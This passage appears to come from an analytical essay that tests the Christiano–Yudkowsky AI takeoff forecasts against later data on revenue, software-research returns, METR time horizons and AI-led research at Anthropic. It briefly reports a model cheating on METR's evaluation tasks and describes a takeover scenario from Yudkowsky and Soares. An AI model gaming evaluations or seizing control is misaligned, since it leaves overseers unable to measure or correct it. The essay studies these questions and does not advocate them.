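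Yudkowsky also said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would pick "a relatively unregulated industry like Codex or anime waifus" (AI companions). Coding was a good choice. Claude Code had been on general sale for less than a year. But weaker assistants were already earning money when it launched, and Christiano had predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants" that would speed up programming well before the end. Much as with the olympiad, he was right about the order of events but wrong about the amounts.

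Christiano's forecast about Nvidia failed in the same direction. He believed that Nvidia's lead over competitors let it sell its graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models, at a tenfold markup. He guessed that the lead would not last and predicted "a relative fall in nvidia compared to other AI-exposed companies". He was happy to use TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures Nvidia's chips, as the comparison. Yudkowsky asked over what period, but Christiano did not name one. He said he had lost the same bet the year before.

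Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $6.5 billion just before the chat to $96.2 billion in the quarter to 26 July 2026, of which $89 billion came from data centres, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). Its markup also grew. Nvidia's accounts give a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of producing the goods, of 65% for the year to January 2022 and 75% for the year to January 2025. Price divided by cost is 1/(1 − margin), so the company's average price rose from 2.9 to 4 times its cost. These averages include cheaper products such as gaming cards, so they are below Christiano's tenfold figure.

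The result of the share-price prediction depends on the missing date. Nvidia's and TSMC's shares both fell in the twelve months after the chat, Nvidia's by somewhat more, so Christiano would have narrowly won a one-year bet. But he would have lost a bet that ran to the end of 2024, when Nvidia's shares were worth about six times as much as in September 2021 and TSMC's about 1.6 times. Yudkowsky had said that readers should be impressed if Christiano beat the market on this, and by the same standard they should count the loss against Christiano.

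The loss has some bearing on takeoff. Christiano thinks no laboratory will get far ahead, partly because he expects competition to close large leads when enough money is at stake. Yudkowsky had remarked that a tenfold markup sounded like a "pretty un-Paul-ish state of affairs", and the markup has lasted for years while the stakes grew enormously. But investors and customers could all see Nvidia's lead, so its persistence is evidence about how long advantages last, but little evidence about whether a new one would appear without warning.

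### Christiano's forecasts for 2024

In the November conversation, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed whether someone in 2024 could hire an artist who spoke no English and talk to them almost seamlessly through a machine translator. Christiano's median forecast was a system about as good as a fairly skilled bilingual person typing as fast as they could. He thought spoken translation would probably work too, with longer delays and higher costs, but that ordinary video calls would not include it. This was a good forecast, as Google did not begin adding spoken translation to its Meet video calls until May 2025.

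Revenue from translation is harder to judge. In the comments on the September chat, Christiano guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and that its annual growth would be closer to twofold than tenfold. Doubling every year from 2021 would give $3.2 billion in 2026. Tenfold annual growth would give $10 trillion, nearly a tenth of world output, so it was never realistic over five years.

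He also stated the idea more carefully, saying that most of the growth, measured in doublings, would happen in years when the value rose less than threefold. A huge jump in one year could prove that version wrong, but nobody publishes the figures needed to check it. Google gives much of its translation away, and chatbot subscriptions include translation without a separate price. Both men had foreseen that translation might not be very profitable, so low revenue would not favour either of them.

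Yudkowsky suspected that GPT-3 already understood enough language to translate really well, if someone knew how to get it to do so. Christiano described what he considered a boring recipe of training a big language model and fine-tuning it on translations. Large language models became very good translators, and both men could reasonably say they had expected it.

Christiano also gave Tesla a one-in-three chance of having full self-driving in 2024. If Tesla did not, he gave Waymo, Google's sister company, a 10% chance of operating in about half of the big American cities. At the end of 2024, Tesla's system still needed a supervising driver, and Waymo served the public in only a few cities. Christiano had given this combination a 60% chance (⅔ × 0.9). That is a respectable result, but Yudkowsky offered no numbers to compare it with.

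### Economic growth and AI companions

Yudkowsky expected "bureaucratic obstacles to prevent much GDP per se" from resulting even if Google spent hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. World output is still growing by about 3% a year, so he has been right about the outcome so far. He allowed that such spending could itself add hundreds of billions to output. The planned $315 billion increase in the four companies' capital spending is about 0.3% of a world economy of roughly $115 trillion, which would be hard to see in the total.

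Christiano did not predict faster growth by 2026, so ordinary growth is not evidence against him. The reason growth has stayed ordinary is also uncertain. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Software companies rarely need a regulator's permission to release a product, so something other than regulation must be absorbing most of the gain, such as the time people take to review code or the limited number of customers who want more software. This supports Yudkowsky's broader point that an economy has many bottlenecks, but not his emphasis on bureaucracy.

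He thought that if ten years passed without any very powerful AI, AI companions could by then be an enormous industry and "an increasingly loud source of (arguably justified) moral panic". The panic began before the ten years were up. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026, and the South China Morning Post (2026) reported on two companies' response in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*.

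In August 2025 the analytics firm Appfigures estimated that companion apps would earn about $120 million that year, not counting web subscriptions or people who use a general chatbot as a companion. From that figure, revenue would have to triple every year to reach $100 billion in 2031. Yudkowsky had chosen companions as an example partly because regulators were leaving them alone, which is already less true.

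### Whether progress became less jumpy

In September 2021, Christiano said that progress in a technology "becomes more and more predictable the more people are working on it", and that this was already happening in deep learning. In November he added that he expected improvements from new model designs to become more regular eventually, "but not by 2024". He did not say how to measure this.

Whether the forecast held depends on the metric. Reasoning models made Epoch's Capabilities Index jump in 2024, even though far more people were working on AI by then than in 2021, but the index has risen steadily since late that year. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose abruptly in 2026. To score the forecast fairly, someone would have to choose metrics without knowing their history, then compare how far they typically departed from trend before and after 2021.

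Even a clear fall in jumpiness on benchmarks would give Christiano's view little support. In the discussion that Christiano and colleagues published, Yudkowsky said he too would normally expect a benchmark trend to continue at the next step, partly because developers aim at the benchmarks. He thought it would be harder to fool people's own sense of how intelligent a system is. Cotra had suggested betting on this, using human judgements of how much sense language models make, but they never agreed on terms.

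## Measuring the approach to a threshold, 2025–2026

Both Christiano and Yudkowsky expected benchmark trends to continue, so another year on trend is weak evidence about takeoff. Since 2025 several groups have tried to estimate how strongly AI progress feeds back into further AI progress, and have compared the result with the level at which the feedback would sustain itself. This is closer to what Fermi's team did with Chicago Pile-1. A good estimate could give warning while benchmarks and revenue were still on trend.

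### Returns to software research

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) considered a future in which AI does all the research on AI software while the stock of computer chips stays the same. They use "software" to mean everything except hardware, including a model's design, training method, training data and the tools around it. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work.

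In the simplest example, one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. The pace depends on whether each doubling takes more or less than twice as much work as the one before.

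Eth and Davidson express this with a quantity r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If S is the level of software and E is all the research effort so far, S is proportional to Eʳ. To double S, researchers have to multiply E by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers share that work, so the time for each doubling changes by a factor of

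2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

This factor is below 1 when r is above 1. The table starts with a doubling that takes one month.

| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the first four doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4× | 30, 61, 122, 243 |
| 0.7 | 2.7× | 30, 41, 55, 74 |
| 1 | 2× | 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 1.4 | 1.6× | 30, 25, 20, 17 |
| 2 | 1.4× | 30, 21, 15, 11 |
| 3 | 1.3× | 30, 19, 12, 8 |

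When r is above 1, the lengths add up to a finite total, about 104 days for r = 2. Physical limits would stop the process before then, but Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect those limits to be just above the level of the first AI that can do all the research.

An r of 1 is a threshold like a multiplication factor of 1 in a nuclear pile. In this analysis, AI could reach the threshold by ordinary steps, without a jump in ability. Takeoff could still be fast below the threshold. At r = 0.7, software improves 32-fold in the first 300 days, which Eth and Davidson say is in the same range as the present yearly rate of AI progress from software and hardware combined.

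### Estimates on both sides of 1

While people still do the research, researchers can estimate r by comparing growth in human effort with improvement in software. They usually measure that improvement by the computing power needed for a fixed result, as Christiano suggested in 2021.

Epoch AI found that the computing power needed to train an image recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. It measured research effort by the number of people publishing in the field, and its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also collected estimates for other kinds of software.

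| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a standard optimisation method) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning from little data by trial and reward | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is especially rough. It comes from dividing a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

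Eth and Davidson thought these numbers were too low for AI because they exclude most new abilities and most improvements made after a model's main training. Correcting each omission might double r, and their best guess was 1 to 4. They then lowered that range to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical data come from years when computing power was growing fast. Many of the discoveries in those years may have depended on extra chips, which let researchers run larger experiments every year. Researchers may also have been finding the easy improvements at each new scale, which they couldn't do with a fixed stock of chips.

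They gave some reasons why AI researchers might get around this limit. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI had forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Whether such predictions would still work for new kinds of model is one of the main open questions about r.

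Training time is another obstacle, since the largest models take months to train. AI researchers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If the first run took two months and each later run were 10% shorter than the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each were 25% shorter, they would fit into eight months. But the gains used to shorten runs couldn't also be used to improve the models, so software progress would accelerate less.

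Eth and Davidson estimated a 30% to 60% chance that, if nobody intervened, progress would accelerate with computing power held fixed. In the table of doubling times, their range for r includes both a process in which each doubling takes twice as long as the last and one in which it takes 30% less time. So they identified r as a quantity to watch, but could not tell which side of the threshold it would be on. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) then modelled how much progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, neither of which r alone determines.

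### Fifteen per cent per point

The definition of r fits a future without human researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derived a condition that also applies while people and AI share the work. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. In their main model this happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

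- the return to research, which corresponds to r;
- the percentage gain in research effort from a 1% gain in AI capability;
- the percentage gain in capability from a 1% gain in software efficiency.

The last two describe how much research increases when software improves. Eth and Davidson in effect set the product of the two to 1, because in their model doubling the software doubles the research workforce.

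Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, since software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. They measured capability on a scale derived from Epoch's Capabilities Index and estimated the last number at 6.5. The product then exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

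To roughly estimate the actual gain, the researchers compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies from that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09¹⁶ is roughly 4. The researchers concluded that the feedback was getting stronger but was not yet strong enough.

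They think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain further below 15%. But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If all of the improvement had come in the last eight points, the gain would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

The 15% figure is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly progress in software efficiency that range from well below threefold to well above it. The table shows the recalculated threshold for some of these estimates, assuming that research effort still grows threefold a year.

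| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5× | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough to reach the threshold. That estimate is the most recent, and research effort may have grown more than threefold in the same period, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

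In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) judged the feedback five to ten times too weak. Cunningham and colleagues' framework can easily produce a shortfall of that size, because it weights each input by its share of spending and productivity surveys cover only human work. If a third of research spending goes on people, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises total research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or 1.6. That is 3% per index point, a fifth of what is needed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would give 1.5% per point, a tenth of what is needed.

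All these calculations leave out a slower feedback, in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. This feedback would make an acceleration easier to sustain. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Acceleration that runs out

Feedback can also be strong for a time and then weaken. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, and making it free cuts it by 50%. Progress would look very fast until the other process accounted for nearly all the cost.

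*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help people pick apples. If the robots can reach only the low branches, they may pick a lot of fruit quickly and then contribute nothing more. METR looked for this pattern in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 of labor. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 of computing each to improve on a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions.

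The speedrun is a fairly severe test, because people had already found the easy improvements. Christiano would expect AI's contribution to rise over successive models until it matched that of people at the same cost. Yudkowsky could expect it to stay small and then rise abruptly, and a long period of gradual gains would be some evidence against that. But the speedrun is a narrow task, and Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes the assumption that general superintelligence would soon follow once AI had automated AI research. Cunningham and colleagues also allow for progress that accelerates in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, while other abilities lag behind. Measurements of AI's contribution to research could therefore wrongly suggest that a broader threshold is near, as well as miss one that is.

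### METR's time horizon

METR also publishes the best-known measure of how much work AI can do without help, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using about 170 tasks, mostly in programming and research engineering. They timed people on tasks that took from seconds to many hours, then ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of human time and took the point where it crossed 50% as the time horizon.

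METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A later correction lowered recent values by up to a fifth. The horizon had doubled every 196 days on average since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later analyses estimated the recent doubling time at closer to four months.

In a simple model, an AI makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate of λ per hour of human work. It completes a task of t hours with probability e^(−λt), so its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is (ln 2)/λ. Halving the rate of mistakes therefore doubles the horizon. If error rates fall steadily, as Christiano would expect, the horizon rises along a smooth exponential. But an AI that suddenly learned to catch nearly all its own mistakes could go from tasks of a day to tasks of a year in one step.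 Yudkowsky's view allows for such a jump without requiring one, so he and Christiano differ only in how likely they think it is.

METR's tasks are now too short to show a jump of this kind. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours. That is near the upper limit of what the tasks could measure, so METR could not have distinguished a model with a horizon of 20 hours from one with a horizon of 2,000.

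Cheating adds further uncertainty. In June 2026, METR's results for one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. That is a difference of 4.6 doublings, or more than thirteen months of progress at 89 days per doubling, which is larger than some of the discontinuities people have argued about.

### The share of research that AI leads

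Anthropic argues in the same essay that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that people need evidence from inside the companies. In September 2026 it published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (AI plays no part in a task) to AL5 (AI works without any human involvement). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least collaborating with people in over 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it.

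IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude then assigned the ratings. To count as fully autonomous, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the AI would have to identify a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use.

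Such a series is hard to project from two points. A straight line through 1% and 26% would reach about 51% in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same points would reach about 92%. The S-shaped curve assumes that the odds that Claude leads a given piece of work grow by the same factor in each period. They rose from 1:99 to about 1:3, and multiplying them by that factor again would bring them to about 12:1.

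A smooth rise in AI's share of the work could also speed up research very unevenly. If AI does a share s of the work in no time and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast. By the same reasoning, Eth and Davidson note that researchers with 95% of their tasks automated could put 20 times as much effort into the rest.

| Share of the work AI does | Speed of research |
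|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4× |
| 50% | 2× |
| 75% | 4× |
| 90% | 10× |
| 95% | 20× |
| 99% | 100× |

Raising the share of research work that AI leads from 26% to 50% adds much less speed than raising it from 95% to 99%, so the share can rise steadily while output rises sharply near the end. Yudkowsky's side can use this to reconcile a smooth index with abrupt results. Christiano would reply that well before then, people would notice research already going two or four times as fast. The table overstates both effects, because people still spend time supervising work that AI leads, and experiments still need chips.

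Anthropic's index is weak evidence on its own because the company is grading itself with its own product, Claude, which may misjudge how much help it needed. It isn't clear which way the company's interests would bias the result, since a high figure may impress customers and investors but alarm regulators. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic believes other developers could reproduce the index and have third parties validate it. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) adds that the company plans to give outside evaluators a level of access to internal data comparable to what its employees have.

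Spending by researchers is easier to measure than autonomy. Willison (2026) highlighted an OpenAI chart of its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents, which rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. He guessed that the last rise came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. But spending is an input to research, so if it rises sharply while software improves no faster than before, the return to research has fallen and the threshold is further away than the spending suggests.

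### A sustained twofold acceleration

Anthropic also checks whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress for a sustained period. When it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it judged that this had not happened. The test is close to Christiano's crossover point, where progress is twice as fast as people could manage alone.

Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views differ, at least in emphasis, on what happens before the threshold. Christiano expects a period of months or longer in which progress is about twice as fast as before but not yet ten times as fast. Measuring such a period would support his view. Yudkowsky thinks progress could go from ordinary speed to something much faster without spending long at double speed, although he has not ruled out a period of moderate acceleration. A finding that progress has not yet reached double speed favours neither view.

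Detecting an acceleration takes time. If the speed of progress had doubled on 3 September 2026, the expected score on Epoch's index three months later would be about 172.3, still within the 90% interval around the existing trend. In the schedule Christiano described in 2021, the third doubling takes three months. An outside observer using only the index might therefore not confirm the first doubling until after the next ones had begun.

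The cause of faster progress matters as well as the speed. Epoch's index began rising faster in 2024, which Epoch attributes to new ways of training and using models. Someone who had looked only for a doubling of the slope could have mistaken this for AI speeding up its own development.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had argued against using world output as a metric, later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its scenario *AI 2027* (2025) uses a series of markers, each with a progress multiplier, meaning how much faster AI research goes with AI's help than without it. At a multiplier of 25, for example, a year of unassisted progress would take about two weeks. The forecasters gave a multiplier of about 5 for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, 25 for one that outperforms the best AI researchers, and 250 for one far better than those researchers.

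The markers describe a takeoff with intermediate stages, as Christiano expects, but the scenario passes through them in about a year. If the next marker came several years after the first, that would be evidence against both the scenario and the sudden view. If an AI jumped from below the first marker to beyond the last, that would be strong evidence against the gradual view, though there might be little time left to assess it. The multipliers are also hard to check, because nobody can observe how fast the same laboratory would have progressed without AI.

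Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from August 2025 that asked about a related event, a threefold acceleration in effective compute by 2029. Effective compute combines computing power with software efficiency. The median probability was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. If the acceleration happens, it will favour the experts' forecast by 2.5 to 1, whereas its absence will favour the superforecasters' forecast by only 1.15 to 1.

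### An answer from the sudden view

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They distinguish easy calls about the future, such as that an ice cube in hot water will melt, from hard ones, such as the path each molecule will take. They regard the outcome of building superintelligence with present methods as an easy call, and the date and the steps along the way as hard ones. A defender of this position can consistently accept every series described here and still decline to predict the next value, but then an unexpected value cannot support the position either.

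They also deny that a takeover has to begin with a runaway feedback loop. In the story they use to illustrate the danger, the AI has largely won before it makes itself much more intelligent. Even an accurate measure of feedback would miss such a system.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the comparison with Chicago Pile-1 by pointing to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Physicists had understood chain reactions for decades, and the operators had instruments, yet the reactor exploded. The two writers stress that such a process can run fast, amplifies itself and leaves little margin for error.

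The physics supports them on how narrow the margin is. In a uranium reactor, about 0.65% of the neutrons appear seconds after the fission that produces them, and the rest appear almost at once. When the multiplication factor is 1.001, the reaction depends on the late neutrons to grow, and its power takes about a minute to increase noticeably. At 1.01 the reaction can grow without them, and its power can multiply within a second. The safe and disastrous values differ by less than 1%, far less than the fourfold range in Eth and Davidson's estimate of r.

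But the late neutrons also make it possible to control a reactor, and AI development has delays of its own. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback with three quantities: how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity, how quickly further improvements get harder, and how long an improvement takes to produce better research. As long as each new generation of AI needs months of training, that last step also takes months, so even a feedback loop well past its threshold would take a while to run away. Sudden progress would require a way around that delay. Eth and Davidson suggest some candidates, such as building better tools around an existing model or changing parts of it directly, which would let an AI improve without another long training run.
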